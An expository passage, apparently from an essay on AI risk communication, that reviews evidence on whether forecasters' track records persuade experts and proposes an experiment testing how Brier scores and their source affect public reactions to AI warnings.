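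Evidence on whether a good forecasting record persuades specialists is discouraging. Superforecasters have some of the best records, but eight weeks of discussion with them did not bring participants concerned about AI risk close to their view. The concerned participants said they would learn something if superforecasters changed their minds by 2030, but much less than they would learn from safety researchers. Both groups gave the most weight to people who already reasoned as they did.

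That study gives no direct evidence about the public, because its participants were skilled forecasters and experts. Ordinary people might care more about a forecaster's record, since they can't judge the technical arguments and need another way to choose whom to believe. They might also care less, because few people have heard of a Brier score and forecasts seldom make news when they come true. If trust in forecasters works like trust in the managers of nuclear plants, one conspicuous failure could outweigh many unnoticed successes.

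An experiment could test whether a forecaster's track record changes how people respond to his warnings. Researchers would show everyone the same warning about AI, with the same probability. One group would learn nothing about the forecaster. A second would read that his average Brier score on 50 earlier questions was 0.12, where lower is better and guessing 50% every time would have scored 0.25. A third would also read that an independent critic had calculated the score, and a fourth would read all of this plus a description of his worst mistake. If the third group became more worried than the first but the second did not, that would suggest that who calculated the score matters more to the public than the score itself.
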